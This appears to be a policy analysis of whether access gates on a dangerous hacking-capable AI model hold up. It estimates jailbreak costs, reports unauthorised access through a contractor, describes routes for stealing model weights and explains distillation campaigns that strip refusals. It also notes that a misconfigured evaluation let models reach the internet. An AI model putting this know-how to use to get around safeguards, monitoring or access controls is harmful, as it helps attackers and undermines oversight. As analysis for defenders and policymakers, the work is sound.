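Suppose, in invented units of effort and money, that the attack takes 10 units with the strong model if anyone can use it and 200 if there is a gate. It takes 40 with an open model, which needs more attempts and more help from the attacker, and 100 without AI. Nobody is offering a copy of the strong model for less than 100.

| Invented scenario | Strong model | Open model | No AI | Effective cost | Added by the gate |
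|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 10 | 40 | 100 | 10 | |
| Gate | 200 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Gate twice as strict | 400 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Gate, but no open model can do the job | 200 | Impossible | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gate, and an open model can do the job for 10 | 200 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose a gate makes a strong model 20 times as expensive for a determined attacker to use. If he can switch to an open model that does the job for four times the strong model's original cost, the gate only quadruples the cost of his attack. Making the gate twice as strict would not affect him, but it would make access harder for honest applicants. Once an open model can do the job at the strong model's original cost, the gate no longer makes the attack more expensive.

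Even if a gate raises the effort an attack takes from 10 units to 40, it stops only some people. Someone willing to spend up to 25 units would have gone ahead without the gate and now gives up, but someone willing to spend 500 goes ahead either way.

The costs also vary from person to person. For a dishonest employee of an approved firm, who can use the gated model, the gate might raise the cost of misuse only from 10 to 12. For an intelligence service whose own hackers can manage without AI, it might raise the cost from 10 to 15. The gate therefore hinders a moderately skilled criminal more than it hinders some of the people who could do the most damage.

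How much a gate hinders someone also depends on their goal. If the extortionist can get a nurse's password for 5 units with a fake login page, he doesn't need the strong model. A gate hinders misuse most when the task is too hard for an open model and hiring human experts would be very expensive.

### How cheap is a hard attack without a gate?

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some idea of what the strongest models can do without restraints. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built a simulated company network with modern defences and no deliberately planted way in. It gave each model a network connection but no account, and asked it to gain administrative control of the research division's systems.

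OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The earlier GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, but cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so $168 corresponds to the 10 units in the example. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that an attacker with a somewhat weaker model might be unable to do this task, however cheap the model was. For tasks like this, a gate around the strongest models could be very valuable until open models catch up.

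The figures would be different for a real hospital. The simulated company had no security staff watching for intruders, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, all of which made the attack easier. But the network had none of the old, neglected systems that many real organisations have, and AISI thought a human guiding the model might get better results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

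### Delay, scale and the risk of getting caught

Forcing an attacker to use a worse method can help even if he eventually succeeds with it. Suppose a software company publishes a fix on Monday and the hospital installs it on Friday. With the strong model, the extortionist might work out how to exploit the flaw by Tuesday. If the open model takes him until the following week, he is too late. (This does nothing for a hospital that takes six months to install the fix.)

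A higher cost per attack also limits how many victims an attacker can target. With a budget of 1,000 units, he could attack 100 hospitals at 10 each but only 25 at 40 each. This assumes he pays the extra 30 units for every hospital. If he could spend 30 units once on a way around the strong model's safeguards, and then use the model for 10 per hospital, he could attack 97.

A developer therefore needs to make attackers repeat the work of getting around its safeguards. It can close the accounts of people it catches and fix the weakness they used, so that they have to find another. Neither measure works on a model that the attacker has downloaded.

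The risk of getting caught also discourages misuse. If the extortionist thinks that using a monitored model gives him a 5% chance of going to prison, and he would accept 1,000 units of effort to avoid prison, the monitoring deters him as much as 50 units of extra effort would. That may be more than the effort of evading the safeguards. But he can avoid this risk by running an open model at home. Monitoring is most useful against people who underestimate it or who need an ability they can't get elsewhere.

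### How hard is it to defeat the safeguards?

The 200 units in the example combine several ways of reaching the gated model, and an attacker will choose the easiest of these too. One way is to "jailbreak" the general release, which means getting the model to answer requests its developer has forbidden. For example, a successful jailbreak of Claude Fable gets around much of the gate on Mythos.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests in which the institute's experts posed as attackers. They found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of forbidden requests, for every system. The answers they got were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

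The effort needed to get past a system's safeguards varied greatly. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one leading system, but getting past another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new method. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas developers defend most heavily. AISI expected a novice to take far longer.

If we assume an expert's time costs $200 an hour, the first jailbreak cost about $33 and the second more than $1,400. The higher cost would not deter a criminal who expects a large ransom. Finding an expert willing to help may be harder for him than paying one. He also might not need one, because a universal jailbreak is reusable. If an expert shares it with 100 people before the developer repairs the weakness, the average cost per person falls to about $14.

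Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and AISI found that progress was uneven. Basic, widely known methods still worked on some recent systems. The experts often found it much easier to jailbreak a model on subjects other than biology, so a gate meant to prevent hacking may be easier to bypass than one meant to prevent biological misuse.

More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, it found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Resistance depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into safeguards.

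Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure of difficulty. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool could replace some expert time with computing power, which is usually easier to buy.

### The weakest safeguards on the market

FAR.AI, an AI safety research group in California, has estimated the dollar cost of jailbreaks. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the group combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into attacks. It tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 designed with expert guidance on each of four leading models, using harmful requests about chemical, biological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of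 the requests in one of these areas.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | More than $14,200 |

According to the accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), these estimates assume an attacker who wants to save money and tries one candidate at a time. Each attempt costs whatever the developer charges for processing the text. If more of the candidates work, he finds one sooner and spends less. The paper also distinguishes ten minor variations of one idea from ten different ideas. A model that falls to ten different ideas is more exposed because it has ten separate weaknesses.

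These results show that the cheapest-route argument applies among closed models. Anthropic may have made Fable very expensive to jailbreak, but an attacker needs to spend only about $58 if Grok can do what he wants, and he doesn't need the hardware to run an open model. His costs wouldn't change if Anthropic doubled its spending on safeguards. xAI could raise them considerably by adopting defences that its competitors already use.

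The subtitle of FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", is true only of tasks that the weakest model can do. A jailbreak removes a model's refusals but does not make it more skilled, so the poor safeguards on Grok and Gemini make no difference to tasks that are too hard for those models. FAR.AI did not measure how useful the jailbroken models' answers would have been to a criminal.

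The dollar figures are also rough, and they exclude the work of building FAR.AI's software for combining attacks. A score of zero doesn't mean a model is secure, because FAR.AI didn't test more complex and expensive attacks that adapt as they go. The US government had got around Fable 5's safeguards in June, though Anthropic may have strengthened them before FAR.AI's test. Even so, the episode shows that a model can do very well against publicly known attacks and still have a weakness that a capable government can find.

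### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

A group of hobbyists apparently got access to Claude Mythos Preview without needing a jailbreak. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported on 21 April 2026 that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source.

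Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems run by an outside contractor, but it did not say that the group's story was true. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic had no evidence that the access had affected its own core systems or extended beyond the vendor's.

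The remaining details come from the group itself. Its members met in a channel on Discord, a chat service, where they looked for information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg's source said he or she worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. The group reportedly combined that person's access with information from a data breach at Mercor, a company that does training work for AI developers. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* reports that the source said the group was interested in "playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them". The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* repeats the group's claims that it used Mythos for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

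Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use the model by then, but weaker evidence of when the access began. It also can't rule out that someone in the group had asked for an exploit.

Jungco reported in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that the investigation was continuing and the full extent of the access was unclear. It is also unclear how the investigation ended, which vendor was involved, and whether the group really had the other models.

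If the group's account is right, its members got around the gate easily. A stranger might have needed months to deceive Anthropic, but these people already had a contractor among them. They could also have let others in. If they had sold access to the extortionist, he could have used Mythos just by paying what they charged, however hard it was for anyone else to get approved.

The group also seems to have used the model for two weeks before news of its access became public. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reported that the group avoided requests about cybersecurity so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. This is partly encouraging, because the fear of detection kept people who had the model from using its most dangerous capability. But they were hobbyists who wanted to keep their access. A criminal who needed only one exploit might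 have asked for it immediately and not cared about losing access afterward.

Filters that look for dangerous requests are poorly suited to catching an unauthorized user who asks for something harmless, such as a website. To catch him, the developer has to verify that he is allowed to use the account, for example by checking his device and whether his employer gave him access. Anthropic's current rules for approved customers, such as expiring credentials, help with this. But the April access reportedly came through a contractor, so a developer needs equally strict rules for its contractors.

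### Why each new partner adds a risk

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, was not surprised by the leak of Anthropic's model Mythos. He said that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access to it, and that each person added made a leak more likely (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

The arithmetic supports him. If each partner has a probability *p* of leaking access in a year, and the leaks are independent, the probability of at least one leak among *n* partners is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose *p* is 1%, which is an invented figure:

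| Partners | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 11 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 200 | 87% |

Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in two months. To keep the overall risk at 39% with 200 partners, it would have to reduce each partner's risk to about 0.25%. It could do this by setting security requirements for new members and limiting the number of seats.

Real leaks are not independent, because many companies use the same contractors and software, and one break-in can expose several of them at once. The partners also differ greatly. A bank with 500 approved users has more people who could make a mistake than a firm with five, but it probably has a better security team.

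The number of partners also doesn't capture all of the risk. The April access reportedly came through a contractor working for Anthropic, which could have happened even if Anthropic had no partners. Contractors can weaken a developer's security in other ways too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator's misconfigured setup let the company's models reach the internet.

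Lindner went further and said that if a random Discord group had got in, China had already done so. This is possible, since a government has far more resources than a few hobbyists and would not reveal its access to a journalist. But he offered no direct evidence, and the hobbyists' success, which depended partly on knowing a particular contractor, doesn't show that anyone else found the same weakness in the gate.

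A larger programme has to expect leaks eventually. If each of 2,000 approved organisations had a 0.25% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be more than 99%. The gatekeeper can still limit the harm by giving each account only the capabilities its owner needs and by noticing quickly when someone else is using it.

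## How can a gated capability be copied?

If the extortionist buys a disk that holds the weights of Claude Mythos, he can run the model without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic's identity checks and expiring credentials no longer affect him, because they only control access to the company's own copy.

A capability can get outside its gate by four routes:

| Route | What the copier gets | Main cost | How complete the copy is | What the gate can do about it |
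|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak of the weights | The model itself | Breaking in, or finding a dishonest insider | Complete | Keep the weights away from users; computer security must do the rest |
| Distillation | A large collection of the model's answers | Buying the answers and training on them | Partial | Withhold the most dangerous answers |
| Independent rebuilding | At most, the knowledge that such a model is possible | Chips, data and researchers | Anything from worse to better | Almost nothing |
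| Spread of the model's products | One flaw, attack program or method | Often close to zero | Complete for that one purpose | Delay it |

### Stealing the weights

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta approved researchers for access case by case, but it sent them the weights instead of giving them accounts on its servers. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them.

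Meta vetted applicants for access to its model, but however careful the vetting was, one leaked copy was enough to let other people use it. At two bytes per weight, the largest version takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable disk. Within weeks of the leak, hobbyists were running a small version on laptops. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but this didn't affect copies people had already saved.

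The gates of 2026 avoid this mistake, so a thief has to steal Mythos's weights from Anthropic or from a cloud company that runs the model. A thief who succeeds gets all of the model's capabilities without paying to train it, but still needs powerful computers to run it. That is a bigger obstacle for a lone criminal than for a government.

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described 38 ways to attack a developer and reach its weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They defined five levels of security by the strongest attacker that each level should usually stop:

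| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough limits of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or a dishonest insider | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers, on an ordinary operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
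| 5 | A leading state's hackers, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND thought that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Vetting customers does not change a company's level, so a company at level 2 could reject every dishonest applicant and still have its model stolen by a criminal gang.

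The size of a model's weights helps defenders. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte (a million megabytes). A thief who can send 10 megabytes a second out of the building needs about 28 hours to copy them. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 0.1 megabytes a second, the thief needs almost four months, and somebody may notice in that time. That limit is still enough to send users about 16 answers of a thousand words each every second. It doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

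It is hard to tell where Anthropic now stands on RAND's scale. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, replaced some outside software with its own, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number could mean that Anthropic is very thorough or that it had a lot to fix, and it may include many trivial faults.

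Anthropic evidently wants better security before it trains a stronger model. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next major model from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the delay was mainly meant to allow time to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what people want. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

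The delay fully protects the future model's weights from theft while it lasts, because they don't exist yet. It also puts Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic loses less than six weeks of work, however. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and that Amodei expects them to recover part of the lost time. The delay helps protect the existing weights of Mythos 5.2 only if Anthropic improves its security in the meantime.

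### Training an imitation on a model's answers

Distillation is a way to copy a model's capability without a break-in. The copier sends many requests to the model he wants to imitate, called the "teacher", and saves its answers. He then trains a "student", usually an existing model that is weaker or smaller, to give similar answers.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with what the teacher wrote and calculates a penalty, called the loss:

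loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁* … *yₜ₋₁*)

Here *x* is the request, *yₜ* is token number *t* in the teacher's answer, *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *p* is the probability the student gave the teacher's token. If that probability is 10%, the token adds 2.30 to the sum. If training raises it to 50%, the token adds 0.69. The program makes small changes to the student's weights to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection.

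The teacher can also generate practice tasks for the student, or grade the student's attempts so that reinforcement learning can reward the good ones. Copiers particularly want the teacher's reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explains that this text reveals how the model divides up a problem, uses a tool or corrects an error. Developers now try to hide it for that reason.

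Distillation is a normal technique that developers use to make cheaper versions of their own models. It can cost very little. In early 2025, according to VentureBeat, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, said they had recreated OpenAI's reasoning model for $450 in 19 hours. A group from Stanford and the University of Washington trained its own version in 26 minutes for under $50. Both groups started with a capable open-weight model, so these prices leave out most of the cost of making the student model.

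The result is also less complete than a stolen model. The student learns from the answers the copier collected, so it may do badly on subjects they don't cover. If it is much smaller than its teacher, it may learn the style of a good answer without learning how to work one out. But a copier who wants one skill doesn't need the rest, and can collect more answers wherever the student is weak.

### The allegations of February 2026

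On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to distill it.

Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax mainly wanted help with programming and using software tools. Moonshot also collected examples of reasoning, data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had Claude reason through problems, grade answers and write replies that Chinese censors would accept to questions on censored subjects.

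None of the three companies seems to have concentrated on hacking, which is only partly reassuring. Carlini and colleagues describe Mythos Preview's hacking skill as a by-product of general improvements, and those improvements were in areas close to what the companies allegedly collected. A student model that learns to program well may therefore become better at writing exploits, even if no one collected exploits from its teacher model.

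Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions. It had compared internet addresses and other technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The evidence is detailed, but outsiders cannot check it without Anthropic's logs.

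Other American developers reported similar activity that month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google described attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models. These reports make Anthropic's account more believable, although OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, compete with the accused firms.

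Anthropic also has a political interest in the matter. It supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and critics cite the success of Chinese models as proof that the restrictions don't work. Anthropic replied that this success depends significantly on abilities taken from American models, and that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. VentureBeat notes that the accusations came while Washington was debating chip exports, and that Amodei had been more cautious a year earlier, when he said he would accept DeepSeek's account of how it had trained its model. He may have changed his position because he had new evidence, because the argument had become useful, or both.

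### How the accused companies replied

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Anthropic made a further accusation in June against the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which did not respond to the state newspaper Global Times before the newspaper published its article. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, did not immediately respond to Reuters about similar claims in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

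The fullest reply came from someone outside the accused companies. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a common technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" to stop China from catching up. His first point is true, and Anthropic agrees with it. It doesn't answer the claim that these companies used fraudulent accounts. (Tian was not entirely a neutral expert either, since Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of accused companies in September.)

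Another common reply is that American developers trained their own models on text they scraped from the internet. Just Security's article acknowledges this as an obvious counterargument. The complaint is reasonable as a matter of fairness, but it has little bearing on whether a gate works, because a copied capability is just as dangerous whether or not the original developer deserved to lose it.

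American copyright law may not help Anthropic much. VentureBeat cites an analysis by the law firm Winston & Strawn, which found it unclear whether a model's answers qualify for copyright. Anthropic could more easily argue that the companies broke its terms of service, but it would struggle to enforce a contract against people who signed up under false names in another country.

### How much does distillation explain?

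Distillation probably explains some of the progress of Chinese models, but nobody outside the companies can say how much. Just Security's article, which argues for sanctions, accepts that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside. The gain probably varies with the skill the company wants to copy, the design of the student model and how well the company can use the data. The article also cites a think tank, the Brookings Institution, which says large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers get close to the performance of American models with much less computing power.

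The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a student model learns, because a small set of well-chosen answers can teach it more than millions of routine ones. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the February total, but VentureBeat reports that Anthropic considered DeepSeek's operation the most technically sophisticated of the three.

A better test would train the same student model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without. DeepSeek or MiniMax could do this, but neither has much reason to publish the result. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the ability of a Chinese model that performs like Claude comes from Claude's answers, its developer's own research or both.

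### The allegations grew

Anthropic's counts rose quickly. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts, as Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports. In September it named seven Chinese companies in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). They were the original three plus Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these totals for four of them:

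| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap in time, so they should not be added together. The September figure implies a much more intense campaign than any in February. At its peak, Alibaba allegedly made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account per day. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account in total.

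Some of this traffic may not have been for training. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi models. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that one request, to analyse surveillance video of a particular person, came from a user Anthropic believed to be affiliated with the Chinese military. If this is true, people Anthropic would never have approved were using Claude itself, and some of them probably didn't know it.

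### Can a gate resist distillation?

Someone who copies a model by training another on its answers can use only the answers they can get. If they ask Fable for an exploit, they should get at most a weaker model's answer, and training on that will not give their model Mythos's abilities. To collect Mythos's answers, they would have to deceive Anthropic's reviewers, use an approved customer's account or jailbreak Fable thousands of times.

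Anthropic's account of Zhipu suggests that safeguards against distillation work to some extent. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic alleges that Zhipu tried to distil Fable 5's cybersecurity skills while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Zhipu allegedly found that the safeguards were degrading its results, so it turned to an older Claude model and another developer's model.

Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights. CAISSI, the US government centre that tests AI models, judged it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity yet released, and Anthropic found that users could easily get around its safeguards. Zhipu's own research may explain much of the model's ability. But if Anthropic's account is right, the gate protected Fable's best answers, and Zhipu still produced a very capable model with help from less protected answers.

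Developers can also make distillation harder for everyone, including people who use only the general release. On 12 October, Anthropic announced that new defences had reduced the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%, though its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) calls the evidence for this early. The company had trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and had become faster at finding groups of related accounts. It banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign's start.

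These are Anthropic's own measurements, and KultureGeek points out that nobody independent has audited them. The range is also wide, since a 90% reduction leaves ten times as much data as a 99% reduction. The measurements concern Claude's reasoning, but if the same reductions applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million and a 90% cut about 15 million. The larger figure is almost as many as all three companies allegedly made in the February case.

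The defences forced some developers to update their software, and Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue from distillers. It estimates that the filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests to discourage repeated attempts, so a legitimate customer could be charged for a request that was wrongly blocked. Anthropic expects distillers to adapt, and acknowledged that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat the new measures.

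Someone copying a model will usually choose the least protected one that is good enough, so the distillers may have switched to another company's models. IBTimes UK cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, after Anthropic's defences improved. Anonymous sources made these claims, and nobody has published the technical evidence. However, OpenAI had said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' reasoning that involved more than 15,000 users. It linked a core group of those users to Moonshot.

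### What governments could do about distillation

According to KultureGeek, the US government has accused Moonshot of copying abilities from one of Anthropic's models into Kimi K3. The government could respond with sanctions, because companies that distil American models currently face almost no penalty beyond losing their accounts.

Just Security's article proposes three steps. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence before selling them controlled American technology. If the companies continued, it would stop American cloud companies from renting them computers for training and sanction the individuals involved. Finally, it could bar the companies from all business with Americans. The article warns that China might retaliate by restricting exports of the rare earth metals that American industry needs.

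The first step may not achieve much by itself. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic still accused the company of distillation in 2026. Stopping the companies from renting computers seems more promising, because they need computing power to train a student model whichever model they copy. Sanctions would mainly affect future copies, since they would not remove GLM-5.3 from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

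### Building the same capability independently

A rival developer may be able to train an equally good model itself, without using Anthropic's weights or answers. This is the most expensive of the four routes because it requires researchers, data and many chips. But the result can be as good as the original or better, and the rival will own it outright.

Restricting access has almost no effect on a rival's ability to develop the same capability independently. It may even attract competitors, since a company that announces a model too dangerous to release also reveals that such a model is possible. A rival could also build a dangerous hacking model unintentionally, as Anthropic did, while trying to make a model better at programming.

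Few companies can do this, but the number has grown. In early 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies had been able to build models at or near the frontier, and that a Chinese company had now joined them. R1's reported training cost of about $6 million was far less than American companies were spending, but it covered only the final training run of the model on which DeepSeek built R1, not earlier research or failed experiments.

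How long a gate is useful depends on how quickly rivals can rebuild the capability independently. Governments can slow them more than a gatekeeper can, mainly by restricting chips. Just Security's article cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power in October 2025 and China about 14%. But Chinese developers have rented computers in other countries, and a US official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled chips.

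A company may combine independent work with copying. According to Infobae, Anthropic alleged that Alibaba also used Claude to build its training systems and research new model designs. Anthropic tried to limit this kind of help with Fable's hidden restriction in June. A thief could take a developer's designs instead of its weights. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic's restricted computing clusters are meant to make its model designs harder to steal.

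A rival may reproduce the capability without the gatekeeper finding out. In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic warned that the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. Outsiders could not download that model, but at least one potential attacker would not need Mythos.

### When the model's products spread

Someone who wants to attack a hospital may need only one output from the model. If an approved researcher uses Mythos to write an exploit and then loses the laptop it's stored on, whoever finds the laptop can use the exploit without access to Mythos. The finder hasn't gained the ability to find new flaws, but may not need it if the hospital's systems have the flaw that the exploit targets.

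Copying the products of a gated capability takes almost no effort and often little skill. An exploit is usually a short program that someone can email in a second, and a description of a flaw may be just a paragraph. These are much easier to smuggle out than a terabyte of model weights, and they are too small for limits on outgoing traffic to stop.

A gatekeeper can delay this by keeping findings secret until the people responsible for the software have repaired it, as Anthropic does. It cannot keep them secret indefinitely, because a finding protects nobody until someone else learns about it. An attacker can also learn from the repair itself by comparing the old and new versions of the program, and then attack machines that haven't installed the update.

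A list of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target for thieves. In April, almost all the flaws that Mythos Preview had discovered were still unrepaired, so a thief who stole the list would have gained much of the model's benefit without needing expensive computers. Approved organisations hold similar lists for their own software, so poor security could expose those lists as well as let strangers use their accounts.

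Methods also spread. After OpenAI launched Deep Research, a feature that searches the web and writes reports, Hugging Face replicated it in a 24-hour challenge, according to VentureBeat. This was possible because much of such a feature is ordinary software around a model, and developers can swap in a different model. The same is true of software that directs a model through the stages of a cyberattack. A published method can make existing open-weight models more useful to an attacker, although it can't make up for all their weaknesses. But withholding methods also makes it harder for other researchers to check developers' claims or build defences.

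### Why nobody can recall a copy

If the extortionist runs stolen weights on his own computers, Anthropic can't check who he is, record his requests or close his account. He can also run the model without the classifiers and perhaps train it to stop refusing.

A distilled model may have weaker safeguards from the start. If the copier saves only Claude's useful answers and discards its refusals, the student model has no examples of refusal to learn from. Anthropic says such models are unlikely to keep the original protections, and Just Security's article also says distillation can erode them. But a student can learn to refuse if its training data includes refusals, and its developer can add new safeguards. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to help with this kind of work, though for censorship. The copier decides what the new model will refuse, and may have different priorities from Anthropic.

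A company that copies the capability and keeps the weights on its own servers can also restrict who uses its model. It could check its customers' identities and cut off criminals, and a government could require it to do so. The company loses this control once it publishes the weights, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3.

A court could order someone to delete a copy, but only if it could identify them and had jurisdiction over them, and they might already have given the file to others. After a theft, the developer can still warn defenders what the stolen model can do, so they know which systems to repair first. But if the thief leaves no trace, the developer may not know about the theft.

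## How much time does a gate buy, and what have defenders done with it?

How much a gate's head start helps defenders depends on how long it lasts and how many vulnerable computers are patched before it ends.

### How long is the head start?

How much time a gate gives defenders depends on the attacker. A rival company may match a gated model within weeks but keep strict safeguards on its own version. A criminal who wants a model with no safeguards usually has to wait for one whose weights he can download.

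Mythos Preview's lead over its nearest rival was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, about as often as Mythos Preview had. Ten runs are too few for a precise comparison, since three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The test also measured GPT-5.5's capabilities, which OpenAI's safeguards may have kept ordinary customers from using.

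How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is a better guide to when a criminal could have the capability on their own computer. In May, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at about four months for AI ability in general. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's index of cyber ability and found that the best open-weight model on it, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

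In June, Anthropic itself forecast that many rivals would match Mythos within six to twelve months. The table counts that forecast from June and the other lags from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag | When others would match Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Open-weight models, general ability | About 4 months | Early August 2026 |
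| AISI, July | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months | Early August to early November 2026 |
| Barry | Open-weight models, cyber ability | 6–7 months | Early October to early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, June | Many rival developers | 6–12 months | December 2026 to June 2027 |

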